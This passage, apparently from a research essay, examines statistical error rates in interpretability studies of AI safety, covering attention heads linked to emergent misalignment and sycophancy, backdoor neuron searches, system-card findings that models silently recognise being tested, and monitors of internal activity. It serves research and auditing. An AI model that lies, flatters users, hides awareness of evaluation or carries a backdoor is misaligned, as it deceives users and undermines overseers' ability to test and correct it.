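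| Training data | Harmful answers, unmodified model | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced | Selected minus random, in points (95% interval) | Interval widened for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | −10.6 (−20.2 to −1.7) | −22.3 to 0.3 |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | −42.8 (−53.9 to −31.9) | −56.4 to −29.5 |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | −31.5 (−44.7 to −19.7) | −47.6 to −17.1 |

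Several parts of this design are better than usual. Haseeb and Tahir chose the layer and the heads without using the nine test prompts, so luck in the search doesn't inflate the final effects. The random sets show how much replacing any five heads in those layers reduces harmful behaviour, which accounts for 5.4 points of the 16-point drop in the medical model. The number of coherent answers rose in all three models, so garbled text doesn't explain the drops. The intervals come from resampling whole prompts, which is correct because 16 answers to the same prompt aren't independent.

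### What ten random sets and nine prompts can show

Each selected set reduced harmful answers more than any of its ten random sets. But with ten random sets, the smallest possible Monte Carlo p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so no single model's result can reach the 5% level. Reaching it would take at least 19 random sets per model, or 59 with a Bonferroni correction for three models. If the three tests were independent, the chance of ranking first in all of them would be 1 in 1,331. However, they may not be independent, because the models share their test prompts and their selected sets share three heads.

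The evidence therefore depends mainly on the intervals, which Haseeb and Tahir didn't correct for the three comparisons. A Bonferroni correction requires 98.3% intervals, which are about 22% wider. The medical model's interval then just reaches zero, while the other two still exclude zero by a wide margin.

The claim that the heads matter in all three models doesn't need the correction for three comparisons, because it already requires all three tests to pass. The published medical interval passes, but it only narrowly excludes zero, and bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with only nine prompts. If the differences between prompts are roughly normal, a standard *t*-interval is about 25% wider. For the medical model it runs from −22.1 to 0.9, which includes zero even without the correction. With the correction, the *t*-intervals are about −26 to 5 for the medical model, −61 to −25 for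 finance and −52 to −11 for sports. The finance and sports results are therefore convincing on these prompts, but the medical result is uncertain.

The intervals apply to an unusual population of prompts. Haseeb and Tahir built the benchmark from harmful and harmless answers that the medical model had produced, so it favours prompts that can draw out harmful answers. On a broader set of 168 prompts, the unmodified models gave harmful answers 27% to 35% of the time, compared with 39% to 51% on the nine test prompts. The intervals also treat the ten random sets as fixed, so they omit variation between random sets.

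The final test also replaces the five heads only as a set. It supports the claim that replacing all five reduces harmful answers, but the effect could come from one or two of them. To test each head's effect, the researchers would have to replace the heads one at a time on new prompts, which means 15 tests across the three models. Haseeb and Tahir say the experiment doesn't establish that the sets are complete or minimal. On the validation prompts, patching the five heads into the original model reproduced about half of the shift at layer 23 for the finance and sports models, but only 22% for the medical model.

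### Whether three shared heads could be a coincidence

Two heads in layer 21 and one in layer 18 appeared in the top five of all three models. If each model's five heads were drawn at random from all 368, the chance of all three models sharing at least three heads would be about 1 in 68 billion. That null hypothesis is too easy to reject, because the top heads all come from layers 17 to 22, just before the layer where the researchers measured the effect. Heads concentrated in a few layers are more likely to overlap by chance.

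A fairer null keeps the number of heads each model has in each layer and draws those heads at random within the layer. In layer 21, the medical and finance models each have two of the 16 heads, and the sports model has three. The medical and finance pairs match with probability 1/120, and the sports model's three heads include that pair with probability 1/40. In layer 18, the medical and finance models have one head each and the sports model has two, so the corresponding probabilities are 1/16 and 1/8. The product of all four probabilities is 1 in 614,400, which is still very unlikely but about 110,000 times more likely than under the first null.

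Even this calculation assumes that the three rankings are independent, but all three models started from the same weights, and Haseeb and Tahir ranked their heads with the same 50 prompts and the same responses. A head that already has a large output in the original model might rank highly after any kind of fine-tuning. They also trained a fourth model on harmless medical advice, which could serve as a computational null. If the same three heads led its ranking, the overlap would be weak evidence about misalignment. They used it for a different check, in which replacing the medical model's five heads barely changed its preference between harmful and harmless responses.

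A transplant experiment gives more direct evidence that the shared heads have similar effects. Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of the three heads from one misaligned model into another and measured the preference for harmful responses. On average, the transplanted output recovered 59% to 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. The experiment again tested the three heads only as a set, and only on fixed responses that the models didn't write during the test. The heads also don't always push towards harm, since on one of the nine prompts, replacing their output with the original model's increased the preference for the harmful response in all three models.

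### A circuit for sycophancy and lying

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that the same small set of attention heads is involved in sycophancy and in lying about facts. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing 13 of the model's 208 heads raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts moved only from 69% to 70%.

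Pandey chose the heads by ranking them twice. The first ranking was based on how much each head's average output differed between prompts where the user was right and prompts where the user was wrong. The second compared true statements with false ones, using different facts. For a model with *N* heads, Pandey took the top √*N* from each ranking, rounded up, and kept the heads that appeared in both. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 matched. Across twelve models from five companies, between 40% and 87% matched.

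Pandey didn't calculate p-values for individual heads or correct for the number of heads, so this search has no error rate for individual heads. A ranking always has a top 15, even if no head in the network matters. Pandey instead tested the size of the overlap by shuffling the head labels within each layer 10,000 times. The overlap was significant at *p* < 0.0001 in all eight models tested this way. The test uses one overlap per model, so it doesn't need a correction for the number of heads. Shuffling within layers accounts for important heads clustering in the same layers.

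The test shows that the two rankings agree, but not that every shared head contributes to both behaviours. Some heads rank highly for almost any task. Chance would produce an overlap of about one head, and unrelated tasks about sentiment or topic produced four to seven times that. When Pandey ranked heads by activation patching in three of the smaller models, the top 15 for the two tasks shared ten heads in Gemma-2-2B, 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only three in Llama-3.1-8B, where the original method had found 21 shared heads out of 32.

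### What the Benjamini–Hochberg correction covers

Pandey did apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to a later stage, a grid of 18 tests covering six models and three ways of intervening on the whole set of shared heads: replacing their output with an average, removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream, and patching in activity from another prompt. Fourteen of the 18 effects remained significant. The published values imply that 12 would also pass a Bonferroni correction, so the result depends little on the choice of correction. Pandey also reports the four effects that weren't significant and offers a reason for each. For example, Qwen3-8B already agreed with the user every time, so its rate of agreement couldn't rise.

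The correction covers these 18 tests, not the search that selected the heads. This is a problem only if the search and the tests share prompts. Pandey describes the prompts as held out for some of the interventions, but not for the grid as a whole. Any bias is probably modest, because the search ranked heads by changes in their activity rather than in the model's behaviour. Such a bias is unlikely to explain a rise from 28% to 81%.

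A larger limitation is that the tests only check whether each effect differs from zero, in either direction. Activation patching lowered the difference between the logits for agreeing and disagreeing by 0.31 in Qwen3-8B and by 0.74 in Llama-3.1-70B, but raised it by 3.73 in Llama-3.3-70B. All three count towards the 14 significant results. The grid therefore shows that the shared heads usually affect sycophancy, but not that they do so in the same way in every model.

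In one of the paper's other groups of tests, outside the grid, Pandey compares how much of the original behaviour returns after patching connections from shared heads and from other heads, in 13 combinations of model and task. The ratio between the two amounts has an uncorrected 95% interval that excludes 1 (no difference) in all 13. A Bonferroni correction, applied on a logarithmic scale, would widen the intervals so that about two of them reach 1.

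Another group tested 16 MLPs on two measures each, and 27 of the 32 uncorrected intervals excluded zero. Pandey rechecked these at a 99.84% confidence level and named ten large effects whose intervals still excluded zero. Widening all the published intervals by the same factor suggests that about 22 would still exclude zero, so most of these effects are strong enough to remain after correction.

### A strict correction and a misleading feature

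Even a strict correction for the whole search can leave a researcher with the wrong explanation. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) studied why GPT-2 small gave the wrong name on 61 of 300 indirect-object prompts. They tested whether each of a sparse autoencoder's 24,576 features differed in activity between the failures and the successes.

The researchers tested 24,576 features for an association with failure and used Holm's correction, which controls the familywise error rate under any dependence between tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/24,576, the next with 0.05/24,575, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. After this correction, 146 features passed. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would have let through about 1,229 by chance if none had a real association with failure.

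Feature 17,491, automatically labelled as related to cryptographic keys, had the largest standardised difference. It was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. But it responded almost entirely to prompts about handing over "the keys", one of eight objects in the templates. GPT-2 small failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about keys and on 19 of the other 255.

The association is real on these prompts, so the correction worked as intended. To test whether the feature caused the failures, Moghadasi and Ghaderi set it to zero on the 45 prompts about keys, and the number of correct answers fell from three to two. When they repeated the search on prompts generated with other random seeds, models still failed on most prompts about keys, but a different feature ranked first in every comparison with the original run. When they removed the prompts about keys from the original data, the number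 of features that passed the correction fell from 146 to five.

The experiment doesn't rule out every causal explanation. Several other features had almost equally large differences, so they may have carried the same signal after the researchers removed one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also point out that the cause could lie in an earlier layer.

### Two significant results in more than 30 tests

Researchers can also help readers judge whether a finding is due to chance by reporting every test they ran. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) asked whether several scoring methods can predict which sparse autoencoder features affect GPT-2 small's output. SHAP, the main method they tested, divides a prediction among the inputs that contributed to it. They compared the scores with the effects of changing each feature directly.

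Their uncorrected tables contain more than 30 tests, and two have p-values below 0.05. They call this "the expected yield under a complete null". Thirty independent tests with no real effects would produce 1.5 such results on average, and at least two about 45% of the time. If they had reported only the two significant tests, the results would have looked like a discovery.

However, the number of significant results doesn't show how small the p-values are. The appendix tables for samples of 20 features include p-values of 0.048 and 0.0001. If these are the two in question, the smaller one would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests, which sets the threshold at about 0.0017.

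In a larger analysis of 116 features, Xie and Al-Moubayed applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction separately to two kinds of probe. Four of eight tests were significant for the linear probe, and two of seven for a small neural network. Three of the four significant linear results come from the same calculation, because SHAP and two gradient methods give identical scores for a linear probe. Counting each calculation once leaves four significant results out of 11.

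They also repeated the analysis with ten random samples of 20 features, and none of the resulting 150 tests survived correction. This is weaker evidence against the scoring methods than it looks. Even without a correction, a test on 20 features would detect a correlation of 0.26, the size they found for SHAP in the larger analysis, only about a fifth of the time. The samples were also drawn from the same 116 features as the original test, so they are not independent replications.

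### Internal evidence in system cards

AI developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before releasing it. Some of the evidence in these cards now comes from inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines what the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it.

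For each test transcript, an investigator used interpretability tools to read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made. Anthropic reported scores of 6 or more for 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises the card for unclear wording, incomplete disclosure and little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

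The percentages and scoring rule that the post quotes don't include a false-positive rate or the number of readouts the investigator examined in each transcript. Both could matter a great deal. Suppose the method flags 90% of transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice. A reported share of 43% would then correspond to a true share of about 41% if the method also wrongly flags 10% of the other transcripts, but about 22% if it wrongly flags 30% of them.

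The number of readouts matters for the same reason as the number of heads in a patching search. If each readout independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misleading, an investigator who examines 500 readouts per transcript will find at least one misleading readout in 39% of transcripts. Requiring readouts to be connected to a specific choice should remove many of these, but investigators would have to measure the error rate to know how many.

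If the transcripts are independent, Anthropic would need about 370 per model for the increase from 36% to 43% to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even then, the comparison would be reliable only if the method made errors equally often on both models.

System cards use evidence from models' behavior as well as their internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The executive summary attributes this to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models during cybersecurity tests.

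### Tools that turn internal activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences. One language model turns the activity into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward explanations that people can understand or that describe the model's computation faithfully.

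Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present these as case studies, which they checked with independent methods such as changing the prompts. Such checks can support an individual case even if the auditors read thousands of explanations to find it. But the abstract doesn't report how many explanations the auditors read or how many failed the checks, so readers can't use it to estimate how often the tool misleads people.

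Researchers are still removing known sources of noise from related tools. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a method that lists the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The earlier version averaged signals from many positions in the text, and some were noisy enough to corrupt the result. The new version mostly discards the noisy signals and also filters out spurious words. It recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, so error rates measured for one version may not apply to the next.

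Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, searched for individual neurons behind backdoors and emergent misalignment by comparing each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original model. This requires far more tests than a search over attention heads. The models had been deliberately trained to have these behaviours, so the researchers could check whether the neurons led an auditor to the right one. They found that the neurons helped, but that classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detected harmful text better.

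In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses more on research that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is the concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will become less informative, making it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text have less to check.

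## How a safety claim should state its error rates

A developer might claim that one attention head causes a harmful behaviour, that dozens of features are involved in it, or that the model has no mechanism for it. These claims can be wrong in different ways, so each needs its own error rate.

### Matching the error rate to the claim

| Claim | Main risk | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| "This head causes the behaviour" | The head has no effect above the minimum | Familywise error rate over everything searched |
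| "These 40 features are involved" | Too many of the 40 are false | False discovery rate |
| "This set of heads is enough" | The set fails on new prompts | One test of the whole set on held-out prompts |
| "We found no such mechanism" | The search missed one | Probability of missing a mechanism of a stated size |

A developer who names one head may then edit or monitor it, and that plan fails if the head is the wrong one. A list of 40 features with a false discovery rate of 10% might include around four false ones, which is acceptable for a shortlist or for a monitor that combines all 40. But if the developer later singles out the strongest feature, the claim is about a single component and should be reported with the familywise error rate.

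The claim that a set of heads is enough is a single hypothesis, however many heads the set contains, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons if the researcher fixed the set before running the held-out prompts. The study of emergent misalignment tested its five heads together in this way.

Researchers should also confirm the sizes of selected effects in new data or shrink the estimates, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, advises.

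### Claims that a mechanism is absent

Errors in reassuring findings are the hardest to catch. People investigate alarms, so a false alarm usually comes to light, but after a reassuring finding they stop looking, and the developer may release the model. Kramár and colleagues describe a similar problem with searches, where finding every missed component would mean patching everything the search was meant to skip.

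Researchers often support a claim of absence with a non-significant test result, which is weak evidence. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a score for hidden reasoning differed from zero in 16 combinations of model, dataset and software setup. Seven results were significant before Holm's correction and six after it. The paper warns that the ten results that were not significant after correction do not show that the score is zero.

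Correcting for multiple tests weakens such evidence further. Suppose a head's true effect is three standard errors above the minimum. An uncorrected one-sided test at the 5% level misses it 9% of the time, but the same test with a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads misses it 65% of the time. A strict correction therefore makes a report that no head passed more likely and less informative.

A safety claim should state how large an effect its search can rule out, as Kramár and colleagues do with their upper limit on missed components. Physicists routinely report limits of this kind. Years before physicists discovered the Higgs boson, experiments at CERN had ruled out, with 95% confidence, a standard Higgs lighter than 114.4 GeV.

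A related method is the equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance how small a change must be to count as no change, then tests whether the true change lies within that margin. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used such margins to support a claim that removing certain parts of a model made no real difference.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026) supports a strong claim of absence. It tests whether attention patterns in two transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells help predict what happens when researchers switch a gene off. Adding attention scores to simple facts about each gene changed the accuracy score, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, by −0.0004, with a 95% interval from −0.001 to 0. That interval rules out any useful improvement on this dataset.

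Another comparison, in T cells (a type of immune cell), found no difference between attention and ordinary correlation, but it used only seven genes. A standard paired test on seven genes would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 20% of the time. Kendiukhov calls this comparison underpowered, yet the study's table of headline claims lists attention and correlation as about equal in T cells.

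Even a precise search can miss a mechanism that its method can't detect. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, meaning a case where the method recovers a known causal structure. Safety researchers can create such controls by training models to have the behaviour, as in the backdoor studies. If the search finds the planted mechanism in each of 59 independently trained models, its miss rate for such mechanisms is below 5%, with 95% confidence. Mechanisms that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find.

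### Two lists of what to report

Two papers already offer lists for interpretability researchers:

| Item | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Asiaee |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The behaviour, the inputs, the questions to answer, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error | The distributions of inputs and interventions, and the score |
| Fit | The error that remains in the chosen explanation | Not listed |
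| Rival explanations | Whether the evidence supports one explanation or a whole class, and if a class, the class itself | Not listed |
| Uncertainty | Confidence sets, resampling, or checks across seeds, datasets and analysis choices | A confidence sequence |
| Targeted sampling | Not listed | The share of targeted samples, and confirmation that the researcher reweighted them |
| Many components | Not listed | A correction, or a warning that the intervals are optimistic |
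| Comparison systems | Tests against computational nulls | Not listed |
| Scope | Whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, its assumptions, and the alternatives left open | Not listed |

The two lists have only the target and the uncertainty in common. A researcher who followed only Asiaee's list could certify a circuit without mentioning that many other circuits do equally well. A researcher who followed only the list in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* could scan 144 heads and report the best one with an interval that isn't corrected for the search. That paper does mention missing corrections elsewhere, as one source of estimation error.

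Asiaee's item on many components is too lenient, because readers who are warned that an interval is optimistic still don't know how optimistic it is. The paper's main text has better advice, which is to report both the plain estimates and the corrected confidence sequences.

### What to add for a search through several levels

Neither list covers a search that narrows from layers to heads. For that, a report also needs:

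- every level searched, including those where nothing passed
- the number of candidates at each level, and how many of them the researcher tested
- the rule for moving down a level, and whether the researcher fixed it in advance
- the family over which the researcher controls the error rate
- the error rate at each level, and whether it covers that level or the whole tree, since the tree procedures differ on this
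- any prompts used at more than one step
- abandoned analyses, such as metrics or prompt sets that the researcher tried and dropped

Readers who disagree with the published correction can apply their own if they have the numbers of levels and candidates. Abandoned analyses are the hardest item to check, because only the researcher knows about them. Software that automatically logs every patched run would make the record more complete, and automated searches could produce one with little extra work.

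### Choosing the family

The same p-value can pass or fail depending on which other tests the researcher includes in the correction. Kendiukhov's study lists 153 statistical tests, of which 95 are confirmatory and have p-values. Of those 95, 63 were significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Kendiukhov then repeated the correction with all 153 tests and with 27, one for each analysis. Of the 17 headline results, 12 stayed the same under all three corrections and five changed.

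For example, a correlation between findings in immune and kidney tissue was borderline, with an adjusted p-value of 0.047 in the family of 95 tests. Adding the other 58 tests, which all had larger p-values, would have raised it to about 0.076.

The 12 stable results are also less impressive than they sound. Kendiukhov writes that all the primary conclusions "remain significant", but several are findings of no difference, such as one with a p-value of 0.73. That result would not be significant under any choice of family, so its stability is not evidence about whether the two methods are equal.

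*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a sycophancy benchmark, reports results for three families of tests. One result fails in the widest family but passes in a narrower one, which the paper adopts because it matches the paper's claims. Reporting all three lets readers see that the result is borderline, but a family chosen after the results are known is less convincing than one fixed beforehand.

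*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) preregistered a family of five tests, but its original analysis left out the correction for multiple tests. An earlier revision corrected over 16 tests, which included some secondary tests and omitted a primary one. The current version corrects over the five registered tests and keeps the 16-test correction as an extra check. None of the registered conclusions changed.

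A family of tests also shouldn't consist only of successes. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* applied Benjamini–Hochberg to its 30 headline rejections, and all 30 passed. They could not have failed, because the procedure keeps every rejection when the largest p-value is at or below 0.05. All 30 p-values were also below 0.001, which is more informative because p-values that small would pass a Bonferroni correction for up to 50 tests.

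*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the useful rule of grouping together any tests "among which one could have chosen a winner". It corrects for multiple comparisons when many interventions are compared with the same baseline, but not when a single comparison was fixed in advance.

This rule also answers a philosophical objection from *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026), which argues that the familywise error rate is relevant only if the researcher draws a conclusion about the joint null hypothesis, that none of the effects exists. A researcher who tests one attention head for an independent reason draws no such conclusion, but one who scans 144 heads and announces the best is claiming that at least one of them has an effect, which rejects the joint null. In a search through several levels, the family should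 therefore include every component the researcher could have reported at any level.

### Norms in genetics, physics and brain imaging

Geneticists who scan the whole genome usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸. This is 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent common variants in people of European ancestry. The threshold is the same whichever gene a team favours, and journals generally expect the finding to replicate in a second sample.

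Associations found through the older practice of testing a few favoured genes rarely replicated. In a 2002 review, Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues looked at 166 reported associations that had been studied at least three times, and only six had replicated consistently. Genome-wide findings have replicated much more reliably, partly because of the threshold and partly because samples grew and replication became routine. The threshold also led studies to miss many small but real effects until they included tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

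Particle physicists conventionally require five standard deviations to claim a discovery. Noise alone would produce a signal at least that strong at a given place with a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. The 750 GeV bump fell short of this standard even before correction for the look-elsewhere effect.

A strict threshold does not protect against faulty measurements. In 2011, the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, with a significance of about six standard deviations. The main cause of the result was a loose fibre-optic cable in the timing system.

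In 2016, a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping published reporting guidelines for brain imaging, which ask researchers to state how they corrected for multiple tests. But standard corrections can fail. That same year, Anders Eklund and colleagues ran common methods on scans of resting people, using invented task timings. Some methods meant to give false positives in 5% of analyses gave them in up to 70%. In 2020, 70 teams analysed the same dataset and reached different conclusions about several hypotheses.

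Interpretability researchers can't use one fixed threshold, because networks differ in size and researchers divide them up differently. But they can copy Eklund's check by running the whole search many times on networks that lack the mechanism and counting how many runs produce a finding. They can also replicate a finding by generating new prompts, which usually takes far less work than recruiting thousands of patients.

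*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the field develop shared guidelines. It cites precedents including MIAME, a standard for reporting experiments on gene activity, and GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. Its first suggestions include running methods on null baselines, testing on held-out data and reporting negative cases. It also warns that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

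### A model report

Here is how a short report might read for an invented search of a network with 12 layers and 144 heads:

> We searched for attention heads that make the model agree with users' false statements. We drew prompts at random from 5,000 user-written questions. On 500 prompts, we patched all 12 layers, then the 36 heads in the three layers that passed. The null hypothesis was an average recovery of at most 0.10. Thresholds of 0.05/12 for layers and 0.05/144 for heads keep the chance of any false finding, across both levels, at or below 5%. Two heads passed. On 1,000 new prompts, they recovered 0.31 and 0.19 separately and 0.47 together (each ±0.02, 95% confidence for all three). None of 19 random pairs from the same layers recovered as much (*p* = 0.05). On the same new prompts, no other head recovered more than 0.08, with 95% confidence. This limit doesn't cover heads that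 matter only in combination. We abandoned one metric after 40 pilot prompts, which we didn't reuse.

Establishing the limit of 0.08 takes most of the computation, because it requires patching the other 142 heads on the new prompts, which uses 142,000 patched runs. The search uses 24,000, and measuring the two heads and the 20 pairs uses 22,000. The researcher can't skip the 142,000 runs, because the search never tested the 108 heads in the layers that failed. Narrowing the search saves computation when the aim is to find a mechanism, but it can't show that the skipped parts are harmless.

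### Objections

Some researchers would say that exploratory work should be exempt from these requirements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* agrees, and says its framework isn't meant for work that generates hypotheses instead of testing them. Lan and colleagues also think that a new field benefits from flexibility early on. An exploratory result needs only a note that the researcher ranked many components and hasn't yet tested the best ones on new prompts. The exemption should end when someone uses the result as evidence that a model is safe or dangerous.

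A more serious worry is that corrections will hide real dangers, as in the example where the chance of missing a head rose from 9% to 65%. Running 2.5 times as many prompts would bring that chance back to 9%. Developers can also use a lenient threshold to decide what to investigate and a strict one to decide what to announce. Screening 144 harmless heads without correction would send about seven to a second round of tests, which is little extra work if missing a dangerous head would do serious harm.

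Others argue that better methods matter more than statistics. Mahale's results partly support this, since the choice of metric caused far more disagreement than the sample of prompts. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the better methods, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. Researchers also need error rates to tell whether a new method is better.

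A valid error rate can mislead if it describes the wrong quantity, and this is the hardest objection to answer. When Asiaee tested a reduced digit network with severe interventions, the network scored 0.674 on one measure of agreement and 0.578 on another, and the two confidence intervals didn't overlap. Both intervals can be correct because they describe different quantities, but neither shows which quantity matters for safety. Asiaee acknowledges that the framework can't guarantee that a metric captures the real mechanism, and recommends reporting results for several kinds of intervention. A positive control also helps, because a metric that fails to detect a planted mechanism is probably the wrong one. Neither step fully solves the problem, so a report should name the exact quantity measured and avoid broader words such as "safe" or "honest".

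### What EU rules ask for

Mahale quotes the passages of the EU AI Act, as amended in 2026, on documenting and explaining AI systems. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

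None of these passages mentions circuits or sets an error rate for an explanation. A provider could file a circuit under them without saying how many components it searched. Mahale's proposed filing rule would require agreement between analyses, but it wouldn't limit false findings.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments that developers can sign. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026.

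According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires signatories to use testing methods that minimise the chance of underestimating a model's abilities or being deceived by it. This requirement addresses missed dangers, but it applies to tests of behaviour and sets no maximum miss rate.

Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists activations, gradients and logits among what evaluators may need to access. That access would be enough for attribution patching, but activation patching also requires permission to change the activations.

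METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has drawn up a template safety framework from the Code. The framework calls for internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and safety margins. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives advice on the first three, mainly for benchmarks and for studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Counting every component searched and testing on new prompts would fit these standards well. But the standards set no numerical limit on false or missed mechanisms, so a developer who relies on internal evidence has to choose and justify its own.
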